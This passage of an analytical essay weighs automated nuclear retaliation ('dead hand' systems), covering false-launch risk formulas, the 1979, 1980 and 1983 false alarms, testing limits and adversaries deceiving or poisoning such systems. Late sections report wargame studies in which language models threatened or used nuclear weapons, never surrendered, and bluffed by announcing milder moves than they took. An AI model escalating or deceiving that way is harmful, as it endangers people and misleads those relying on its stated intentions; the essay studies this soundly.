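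The fullest reply, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputed the claim that new weapons leave a president too little time. O'Brien pointed out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long distance, so leaders would have more warning, although they would find it harder to tell where the weapon was going. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. This only partly answers Lowther and McGiffin, who took their six-minute figure from hypersonic cruise missiles, which an enemy could launch from much closer. O'Brien still thought AI software would help to keep a crisis stable by quickly connecting separate pieces of intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship at a warhead storage base and later of the same ship unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after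 the Cuban missile crisis.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later helped run the British survey experiments on automated threats, doubted that Washington would want the system. He told Field (*Strangelove redux*, 2019) that a state with secure retaliatory forces can probably cope with some changes in the speed of an attack because it can always respond later.

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, were more sympathetic. They thought the weaknesses of the American command system deserved serious attention and that calling the proposal crazy would not help. But they saw no need for the United States to build a dead hand just because its rivals were adopting AI.

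### Nobody to stop a false launch

A short chain of events is enough to cause a false launch. A sensor or a program mistakes something else for a nuclear attack. The links to the leadership happen to be down, or the system's design does not require it to check them. The system launches missiles that nobody can recall, and the target country detects a real attack and fires back.

Where officers make the final decision, one of them can break this chain by doubting the evidence, as Stanislav Petrov did with the Soviet satellite warning of 1983. Horowitz told Field that the risk with automation is that a future Petrov will not use his judgement, "or that there is no Petrov".

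Advocates can fairly reply that officers are an unreliable safeguard. Petrov believed most of his colleagues would have started a war, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, a book extract. Field describes a study of pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards reported supporting evidence that had never existed.

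Even an unreliable safeguard is better than none. An officer who would refuse one false order in four reduces the risk of a false launch by a quarter. He might also refuse a genuine order, but that weakens deterrence only if the enemy thinks refusal is likely enough to risk an attack.

Lowther and McGiffin compare their safeguard, a set of algorithms that must all agree, to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They also note that none of about three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, because the weapons had redundant safety features. But the algorithms might make the same mistake more often than Lowther and McGiffin expect. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train the algorithms on simulations, and an error in a shared simulation could mislead all of them at once.

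The safety record is not very reassuring either. The features on those weapons were meant to keep a damaged bomb from exploding, whereas a dead hand treats damage to the command system as a reason to launch. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that early B-52 bombers carried a "fail-fatal" device that would have detonated the bombs if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

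Errors can also accumulate. Reiner and Wehsener identified 99 parts of the American command network from public sources and judged that about 39 per cent of them could plausibly use deep learning, AI based on many-layered neural networks. They estimated that more than 93 parts of the whole network might use it, although no designer they spoke to had mentioned such a plan. They asked what would happen if many of these parts passed their mistakes upward, but gave no figure. If, for example, each of 93 parts was wrong once in a thousand cases, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Most of these errors would be harmless, but there would be fewer people to catch the rest.

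Builders could make the system more cautious by having it tolerate gaps and contradictions in its data, but O'Brien asks how it would then solve the problem any better than the people it replaced. A system that waits for clear evidence loses much of its speed advantage.

### How safe the system would have to be

An illustrative calculation shows how small the risk of a false launch would have to be. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a deliberate decapitation strike, and an automatic system halves it. The system then reduces the yearly risk by 1 in 20,000. If its own chance of a false launch is higher than 1 in 20,000 a year, it adds risk on balance. More generally, let a be the yearly chance of a strike without the system, h the share of those strikes it prevents, and f its yearly chance of a false launch. The system adds risk when:

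f > a × h

Nobody knows the value of a. Someone who puts the chance of a decapitation strike at 1 in 100 a year could accept a false-launch risk of up to 1 in 200. Advocates and critics can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about whether to build the system. A good safety record would not settle that disagreement, because a system with a 1 in 100 chance of a false launch each year would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without one.

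The value of h depends on what backups the state already has, and for the United States a half looks high. Hays describes the E-6B, an aircraft that can relay orders to submarines and launch intercontinental missiles from the air if the ground centres stop working. A senior officer on board, with a staff of about 20, has the authority to direct nuclear operations. But the aircraft depend on airbases and refuelling, and modern air defences threaten them. O'Brien suggests further measures, such as more mobile command posts, sealed letters for American submarines, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. If people and aircraft already prevented most strikes, and an automatic system prevented only a tenth of the rest, the limit on false launches would fall to 1 in 100,000 a year.

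The formula also treats the two disasters as equally bad. A false launch would probably destroy both countries, because the victim would retaliate. But a successful decapitation strike might destroy only one. Anyone who counts the lives on both sides should therefore set a stricter limit.

### Arming it only in a crisis

A state could reduce the risk by keeping the system off in normal times. Perimeter was mostly dormant, and Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president switch to automatic mode during a nuclear crisis.

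Suppose a system that is always on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch each year, which is 20 times the limit of 1 in 20,000. If crises take up 1 per cent of the time and false signals are no more common during them, switching the system on only in crises reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000 a year. This also gives up part of the benefit, because the system cannot deter an attack outside a crisis. If half of the decapitation risk arises in crises, the system reduces the yearly risk of a strike by 1 in 40,000. That is still more than the risk it adds, so the system is worth having.

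The answer changes if false signals are more than two and a half times as common in a crisis as at other times. The table shows the results if they are 20 times as common. All the figures are illustrative averages over 100,000 years.

| When the system is on | False launches | Strikes prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, with false signals equally common at all times | 100 | 5 | 95 more disasters |
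| Only in crises, with false signals no more common then | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 fewer |
| Only in crises, with false signals 20 times as common then | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 more |

The figure of 20 is invented, but there are good reasons to expect more false signals in a crisis. Both sides move their forces and raise their alert levels. O'Brien notes that an adversary has every incentive to flood the other side's sensors with misleading data before a crisis, if only to gain some local freedom of action. Once fighting starts, attacks on sensors and communication links can cut off data when the system needs them most. Conventional operations may also affect nuclear systems more directly. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) quotes General Hyten as saying that the Pentagon's new command network, which mainly serves conventional forces, and its nuclear command network "are intertwined".

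A dead hand that depends on two signals is particularly vulnerable to false alarms in a crisis. Suppose it launches only if it detects a nuclear explosion and has also lost contact with the leadership. In peacetime each false signal is rare, and the two hardly ever coincide. If a crisis makes each of them ten times as likely and they are independent, they become a hundred times as likely to coincide. In a war they might not be independent, since a heavy conventional bombardment could cut communications and falsely trigger the explosion sensors at the same time.

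Leaders could reduce this exposure to minutes by activating the system only after an early warning of a missile attack, as in Podvig's account of Perimeter. But if that warning was false, one of the main safeguards would already have failed by the time the system was activated.

### When a limited war looks like an all-out attack

During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, striking close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

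A system like Kahn's, which counted nuclear explosions, would not have responded either, but the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to incoming weapons. In Pakistan's position, it would have had less than a minute to determine whether a missile heading for the area around the nuclear headquarters was the start of a decapitation strike.

A system that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating could still overreact to a limited attack. A state losing a conventional war might use a single nuclear weapon against a military base to shock the other side into negotiating. A human leader could respond in kind, hold back or talk. A machine designed to respond to an all-out surprise attack might detect the explosion, register that communications were down after weeks of fighting, and launch everything. The threat of massive retaliation might deter a surprise attack,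 but carrying it out in response to a single strike would turn a limited war into an all-out one.

The prepared responses in Lowther and McGiffin's design would help, because the machine could answer a small attack with a small response. But a president would have to choose them in peacetime, without knowing how the war would start or what he would have just told the enemy. Klare argues that AI systems cannot judge context or intent, such as whether a sudden movement of troops is an attack or a routine rotation, and may assume the worst. He goes too far in claiming that machines are incapable of doubt, since a program can assign a low probability to an attack. Its builders would still have to decide in advance how much doubt should prevent a launch, and the right amount might be very different in a border war than in peacetime.

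### What a rival might think it is for

Deterrence also requires reassurance, which means convincing an enemy that he will be safe as long as he does not attack. Geist and Lohn warn that an enemy may mistake forces meant for retaliation for a first-strike threat or a doomsday machine. Their example is Poseidon. They think Russia probably meant it for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as something out of *Dr. Strangelove*.

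A rival could have more practical grounds for suspecting an automatic system. A state planning to strike first would want fast warning, rapid launch procedures and some protection against the killing of its leaders in response, and a sophisticated dead hand would have the same features. If a government installs them, then moves its leaders to bunkers and switches on automatic mode, a rival that sees this may conclude that an attack is coming and decide to strike first.

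Shanahan thinks the danger is greatest if a state combines automated launch with AI that can track mobile missile launchers and submarines. A rival would then have reason to fear losing its own ability to retaliate, whatever the automatic system was for. Shanahan adds that a state could cause alarm merely by appearing to reduce human oversight.

The owner could try to calm such fears by publishing what triggers a launch. A machine that launches only after nuclear explosions on home soil is no use for starting a war, so a rival who believes the description has little to fear from a working system unless he attacks. This is a good answer for a simple system like Kahn's, but the rival would have to trust the description without inspecting the software, and the same communication links could carry an order for a first strike. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so there is no historical test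 of how a rival would react.

### Reasons to attack the machine

Lowther and McGiffin want the president to tell the enemy when he switches the system to automatic. Until the switch, killing him might still prevent retaliation. An enemy already considering a decapitation strike would have a reason to attack before then, and might attack sooner than planned because the timing of the switch would be uncertain. Leaving the system on permanently would remove this incentive, but it would greatly increase the time in which a fault could cause a launch.

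Even with the system on, an enemy might think he could defeat it. Geist and Lohn report that participants in a RAND workshop, asked how they would stop an AI system from tracking their missile launchers, suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. A similar plan might look attractive against a dead hand. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that learn to produce realistic fakes, thought most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to deception. An enemy who found a way to disguise an attack would have a reason to use it soon, before the system's owner discovered and fixed the weakness.

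A cautious enemy would hesitate to try disabling the machine, because he could not rehearse on the real system. Blinding sensors and cutting links is also how a decapitation strike might begin, so a failed attempt could set the machine off. That risk would discourage some attackers, but an enemy who only wanted to sabotage the system, with no plan to use nuclear weapons, could start a nuclear war by accident. An enemy can attack human command posts too, but officers who find their links cut can try another radio or wait.

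### Ending a war after the machine has launched

Nuclear command includes stopping a war as well as fighting one. American doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, covers using, terminating and disabling nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article also says that leaders need continuous communication with their forces for "nuclear war termination", but it does not explain how an automatic system would help end a war.

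To stop the fighting, someone must have the authority to offer terms, and the forces must obey an order to cease fire. Suppose an automatic system has launched some of its missiles and is holding the rest. A surviving minister emerges from a shelter and wants a ceasefire, but the system has already classified everyone with authority as dead and will not accept his order. If the enemy realises this, it gains nothing by holding back and may destroy the state's remaining forces and cities.

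Part of this problem would exist without the machine, since an attacker who kills a government also kills the people who could have negotiated with him. The objection applies mainly to a system that can fight in stages, because a doomsday machine that launches everything at once leaves nothing to call off. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because graded responses make the system less dangerous in a limited war but also make it more likely that some of the war can still be stopped after the people who could negotiate an end to it are dead.

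The designers could give surviving officials a code to halt further launches. This might save many lives, but the enemy would have a strong reason to steal the code. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", technical barriers against AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A barrier strict enough to prevent any automatic launch would defeat the purpose of a dead hand.

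### If other states build one too

A state that built a safe enough system could still end up worse off if its rivals copied it. Suppose its system has a 1 in 25,000 chance of a false launch each year, just inside the limit of 1 in 20,000. If a rival builds an equally safe one, the chance that either launches by mistake is about 1 in 12,500 each year. The rival's system doesn't protect the first state from decapitation, and the first state can't control how well the rival maintains it.

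Su and colleagues describe how fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces, and Lowther thought the United States might feel this pressure too. Systems copied from another state might also be worse than the original, because a poorer state could have fewer sensors and a much closer enemy. Su and colleagues think Pakistan's experience in 2025 gives it a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

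Kahn's imaginary computer had only one enemy to consider. Today nine nuclear states have overlapping rivalries, and Geist and Lohn note that China sees the United States, Russia and India all as potential adversaries. A Chinese system would therefore have to identify the attacker, possibly using damaged sensors, and a mistake could bring an uninvolved country into the war.

Automatic systems might also react to one another. Klare imagines a "flash war", similar to the sudden stock-market crashes that trading algorithms can cause. One country's system mistakes a military movement for a sign of attack and orders preparations to retaliate. The other side's system detects these and orders preparations of its own, and the two keep escalating until both launch. This could happen only with systems that respond to warnings or preparations. Systems that waited for nuclear explosions would not escalate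 in this way, but a false launch by one could still set off the other.

There is some evidence that states can choose not to copy a rival's dead hand. The United States had its own rockets for sending launch orders, but according to a history quoted by Reiner and Wehsener, it never turned them into a dead hand "out of fear of accidents". It has known about Perimeter since at least 1993 and, as far as the public record shows, has not built anything similar. But its nuclear forces are more secure than those of most nuclear states, so its restraint is weak evidence of what Pakistan or North Korea would do. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to bring AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he expected this to become more likely without agreements or accepted norms against it.

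Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce the pressure on states to copy each other, because a government would have less need for a machine that can launch within minutes if its rivals were not preparing to launch that quickly.

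## Whether an AI could tell that an attack has happened and the leaders are dead

An automatic system can fail by launching when nobody has attacked or by doing nothing after a real attack. Better AI could reduce errors from misreading evidence, but it can do much less about a severed cable or a destroyed radar.

### What has to survive the attack

At least five things have to keep working for the state to retaliate: the sensors, the power supply, the computers, the links to the forces, and enough of the weapons. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and even a program that interpreted the evidence perfectly could not raise it. Raising each part's chance to 95 per cent would raise the combined chance to 77 per cent. A state would do that mainly by adding concrete, spare generators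 and extra transmitters.

AI can help a little. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could conceal weapons, deploy decoys and help restore damaged command networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, mentions AI that could reroute messages as conditions change. But software can only reroute a message if a route still exists.

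A learned system might also be easier to disable than a simple one. Kahn's imaginary computer only had to count explosions. A system that combined radar, satellite, seismic and radio data would need more sensors and links, and an enemy could attack any of them. The United States is only now replacing many analogue parts of its command system with digital ones, and Hays warns that the change adds speed and resilience but also creates new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference.

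Damage to the equipment also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors, the cause may be an attack or a technical fault. McDonnell and colleagues describe an AI that wrongly flags such a loss of contact as a likely attack, prompting a leader to escalate. In an automatic system, the same error could contribute directly to a launch.

### What the system has to work out

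If the equipment survives, the system has to determine whether nuclear weapons have exploded on home territory, who fired them, and whether the leaders are silent because they are dead.

The explosions are the easiest part of an attack to detect. A nuclear explosion produces a distinctive flash, a shock wave, radiation and an electromagnetic pulse, and Perimeter had sensors for some of these signs. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so engineers could use real recordings to train a program to tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a burning ammunition depot. But most of those tests took place underground, in peacetime and with working instruments. An attack might set off dozens of explosions within minutes, and the early ones might damage the sensors needed to detect the rest.

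Identifying the attacker is harder. Explosion sensors can show where a bomb went off and roughly how powerful it was, but not who sent it. Satellites and radars, if they still work, can trace a missile to its launch site, but that may not identify the attacker if the missile came from a submarine in the open ocean. A smuggled bomb leaves no track. Laboratories can learn something about a weapon's origin from its debris, but this can take days. A system that launches after an hour of silence would have to act as if the attacker were whichever enemy its owner was already fighting or feared most. Another state that wanted those two countries to destroy each other could exploit this.

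Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because leaders who don't answer may be dead, cut off by the attack, or hiding and unwilling to transmit. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors have confirmed a nuclear explosion and there is an even chance the leaders are dead. If living leaders would fail to answer only 5 per cent of the time, silence raises the probability that they are dead to about 95 per cent. But if damage to communications means that living leaders would fail to answer 60 per cent of the time, silence raises it only to about 63 per cent. Silence is therefore generally weaker evidence that the leaders are dead when an attack has also damaged the network.

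An AI system could look for other signs of life, such as traffic on civilian networks or aircraft leaving the capital. It could also wait. People repair broken links, so a long silence is better evidence than a short one. But waiting uses up emergency power and gives the enemy time to destroy more weapons.

The system also has to identify whose silence matters. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI that gives launch authority to the most senior survivor who can still communicate with the forces. If the AI chose the wrong person and a second system sent launch orders automatically, there might be little time to stop an unauthorised launch. An automatic system also could not distinguish a lawful successor in a shelter with a broken radio from a dead one.

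### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems have made serious mistakes on a simpler task, which was to report whether missiles were on their way.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had been woken and was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

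The usual explanation is that a technician had loaded a training tape into a working computer. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said test data had accidentally entered the operational warning system. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* says nobody understood why the computer then sent the exercise data to the main American warning centres. NORAD's commander later said that the exact failure could not be reproduced, according to UPI (2019).

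A failed computer chip caused false alarms on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The warning system regularly checked its lines by sending messages in the same format as real warnings. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip filled in other numbers. According to the Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, the screens on 3 June showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, which made operators suspicious. The computers produced almost the same information again on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines.

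NORAD added safeguards to keep test data out of the live system and changed the format and error checking of its messages. These repairs addressed known faults, but false reports continued, according to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony given about four years after the alarms.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. The usual explanation is that its sensors mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the exhaust of missile engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, said the computer gave the report its "highest" level of confidence. He had "a funny feeling" in his gut, put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear weapons, gives this account. Launching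 only five missiles would have been a strange way to begin a nuclear war, because the Soviet Union would have had thousands of warheads left to retaliate with.

People caught these errors by looking for evidence that did not come from the faulty part, by noticing that the numbers made no sense, or by doubting that anyone would attack in that way. A program could do the first two. To do the third, it would need written rules or examples from which to work out what an enemy is trying to achieve.

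Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that automated parts of the warning system might occasionally give ambiguous or misleading indications. According to Time, he also assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information. He could give that assurance because people decided whether to launch, and automatic launch would remove them from the decision.

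### Why an accurate system could still be wrong half the time

Because real attacks are so rare, false alarms can make up a large share of even a very accurate system's triggers. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of triggering falsely on a day without one. The table shows the average results over 100 million days, both at this rate of attack and at a rate ten times lower. All the figures are illustrative.

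| Daily chance of a real attack | Real attacks | Attacks detected | False triggers | Share of triggers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 100 | About 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 100 | About 50% |

More generally, let p be the daily chance of an attack, s the share of attacks the system detects, and q its daily chance of a false trigger when there is no attack. The share of triggers that are false is:

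q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + s × p]

The machine is equally accurate in both rows. The second row happens to match the odds Petrov gave, though he was relying on instinct.

The designers would need p, the probability they would give an attack before looking at the sensors, to know how far to trust a trigger. They cannot estimate it well from past nuclear attacks, because the only two were in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. Somebody would have to choose a number, or let the system adjust it in response to political events. In a severe crisis, p might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. If q stayed the same, only about 1 trigger in 1,000 would be false. If the crisis also made false signals a hundred times as common, the share of triggers that were false would return to about 9 per cent.

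The yearly risk also depends on the period each chance covers. If a one-in-a-million chance of a false trigger applied to every minute instead of every day, and each minute were independent, the system would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false trigger in a year.

### When sensors fail together

Engineers might try to limit false triggers to one day in a million by requiring two sensors to agree, each of which gives a false signal on 1 day in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false signals has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a shared software fault. Both would then give false signals together on about 1 day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the engineers calculated. With a 1 in 100,000 daily chance of attack and the same 99 per cent detection rate, about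 91 per cent of triggers would be false.

In 1979, several command centres received the same false warning of an attack, but their agreement was weak evidence because the data all came from one computer, which was running a training tape. Satellites provided a useful check because their data did not depend on the tape.

AI could add shared errors that are harder to find. If one model cleaned up the radar data, another cleaned up the satellite data, and a third combined the two, a fault in software shared by the first two could produce matching errors that the third would treat as independent confirmation.

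Statisticians can allow for connections between signals if they know about them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model of an analyst who revises the probability of an attack as signals arrive, some independent and some correlated. The paper applies the model to Pearl Harbor and concludes that it might have given American decision-makers valuable information, even though each possible attack seemed unlikely. But the analyst in the model has to decide whether to warn a superior or wait for more evidence. A 10 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify warning a president but not launching missiles, because someone can still correct a false warning, even if it does harm.

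### Training a system for a war nobody has seen

AI generally works best when developers have many examples of the task and can see whether the answers were right. Developers rarely have either in war, according to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. It contrasts war, where the enemy hides, lies and changes methods, with commerce, where companies can collect large amounts of data under fairly stable rules.

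The article revives an objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable only after people have repaired it in use. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter and that soldiers kept debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

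Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, and a retaliation system has an easier job than the shield, which had to hit thousands of fast objects and ignore decoys. Still, his argument about testing applies to any software that has to work the first time it is used in real conditions. Neural networks may handle small differences from their training examples better than hand-written rules do, but nobody can be sure in advance which wartime differences would be small enough.

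Developers have plenty of peacetime data, but McDonnell and colleagues warn that the same event can mean different things in peace and war. In peacetime, a massive cyberattack might look like grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy who chooses a cyberattack over a missile strike may be trying to calm things down. An AI trained mainly on peacetime data might miss this.

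Simulations can supply some of the missing cases, but Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop with 30 specialists, who thought AI most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the results. They thought it riskiest where the stakes are high, there is little reliable data and humans have little chance to oversee it. Automatic retaliation would meet all three of those conditions.

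An enemy could corrupt the system's training data, as the Subversionists at RAND's workshops feared, or imitate the leadership. Shanahan worries about faked recordings of political and military leaders. A convincing one could prevent retaliation by causing the system to classify a murdered president as alive. Secret codes would guard against this, but the system would then classify a living president who had lost his codes as dead. Designers often can't make one of these errors rarer without making the other more common.

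### Sixty thousand years without a mistake

The earlier illustrative calculation suggested that an automatic system would increase the overall danger if its chance of a false launch were above 1 in 20,000 a year. How could its builders show that the chance was lower than that?

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. If f is the yearly chance of a false launch, the chance of n years without one is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/f when f is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 20,000, the builders would need about 60,000 years without a false launch. If one occurred during the test, they would need about 95,000 years in total to support the same claim.

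A higher limit of 1 in 200 a year would shorten the test to 600 years. Sixty years without a mistake would show only that a dead hand's error rate was probably below 1 in 20 a year.

Testers could gather evidence faster by running many simulated copies of the system at once. A thousand copies could accumulate 60,000 years of operation in 60 years, or much sooner if the simulation ran faster than real time. But the results would be reliable only for the conditions simulated. If the programmers had left out the sort of mistake that happened in 1979, every copy would pass the test despite having the same flaw. Any significant change to the software would also weaken the evidence from earlier tests, and a system that needs regular retraining would change often.

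Engineers can estimate a system's reliability without waiting for a disaster. Aircraft makers, for example, test components separately and calculate how often several will fail at once. Builders of a dead hand could do the same, and this would give good evidence about its power supplies and radio links. But the calculation depends on knowing which failures are connected, and it would help little in judging whether a program would misread a kind of war that has never happened.

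At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, no participant knew of any official process or measure for judging proposals to use AI in nuclear command. At the federation's 2026 meeting, participants said policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their systems would behave.

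### How current models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, in imaginary nuclear wars. The largest such test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight leading models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

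In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

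Inconsistency is the bigger concern for anyone considering automation. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But the most consistent model in these scenarios, Google's Gemini, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A government could reduce the randomness to get the same answer more often, but the model might then give the same wrong answer every time.

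The models' choices also depended on the country and the wording. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, since states have different forces and doctrines. When added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A dead hand would operate only when the state's survival was at stake, so its builders would need to know how a model behaves when told that it is.

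The scenarios were multiple-choice questions in English, and the models could not negotiate or ask for more information. The questions had no correct answers to compare the results with. No human experts took the same test, so the study does not show whether the models were more or less consistent than people would have been.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study that the AI Frontiers commentary cited, used longer and more realistic exercises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

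Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. This could matter for automatic retaliation, where time is always short. But the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

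The games also included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and accidents turned two severe GPT-5.2 attacks or threats into all-out nuclear war. The player knew the action was a mistake, but the rival had no way to tell. A country targeted by a false launch would be in much the same position as the rival.

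The models' predictions of their rivals' moves are the part of the study most relevant to detecting an attack. They were often accurate in open-ended games but were sometimes badly wrong when a deadline changed a rival's behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. On the final turn, Gemini cited this habit and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that such bluffing might conceal a real strike but still predicted only a threat. A retaliation system trained on peacetime behaviour could make the same mistake.

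Twenty-one games are too few to support precise percentages. Payne also had the models play characters whose personalities he described, in contests that one side would win, which may have encouraged aggression. Neither study gave a model raw seismic readings or radar data and asked whether an attack had taken place. A real dead hand might use a specialised program for that rather than a language model. The studies are good evidence against letting these models choose a nuclear response, but weak evidence about whether some other AI could detect an attack.

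### Could AI make warning more reliable?

People also make serious mistakes, and Shanahan writes that they "are and will forever remain highly fallible". A person apparently set off the 1979 alarm, and a program that compared incoming data with stored exercises might have recognised the training scenario in seconds. In 1980, a simple check for impossible changes could have flagged a count that went from 2 to 0 to 200. Shanahan opposes giving AI any authority to launch, but he thinks it could improve early warning and track an enemy's forces more consistently.

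Participants in the 2025 workshop generally saw little risk in the older, rule-based AI that the United States already uses to combine warning data. They worried more about generative AI, which might introduce false information. Some thought AI analysis could correct human biases. McDonnell and colleagues also see ways for AI to give leaders more time to decide, but they warn that leaders might misunderstand its answers. A leader who asks whether an attack is "likely" may get a yes because the estimated probability is just above 50 per cent, and take it to mean that an attack is almost certain.

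Better detection would make an automatic system safer. If AI cut the daily false-trigger rate in the earlier example from one in a million to one in ten million, the share of false triggers in the table's second row would fall from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But it would also help a system in which people make the final decision. If officers then rejected half of the remaining false triggers and accepted all the real ones, the share would fall to about 5 per cent. Their judgement would make the system safer as long as a launch needed both the machine's trigger and their consent. If officers could also launch without the machine's trigger, their mistakes would add to the danger.

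This advantage would shrink if the officers trusted the machine too much to check it or, like Perimeter's crew, had nobody left to ask. Separate sensors and more than one way to contact the outside world could help them more than a better algorithm would.

Speed can also be a disadvantage. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that delays in human and diplomatic channels can help calm a nuclear crisis. In 1979, the satellites showed within six minutes that no missiles were coming. A system launching within one minute would have had to decide without that evidence.

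## Whether any nuclear state needs automatic launch

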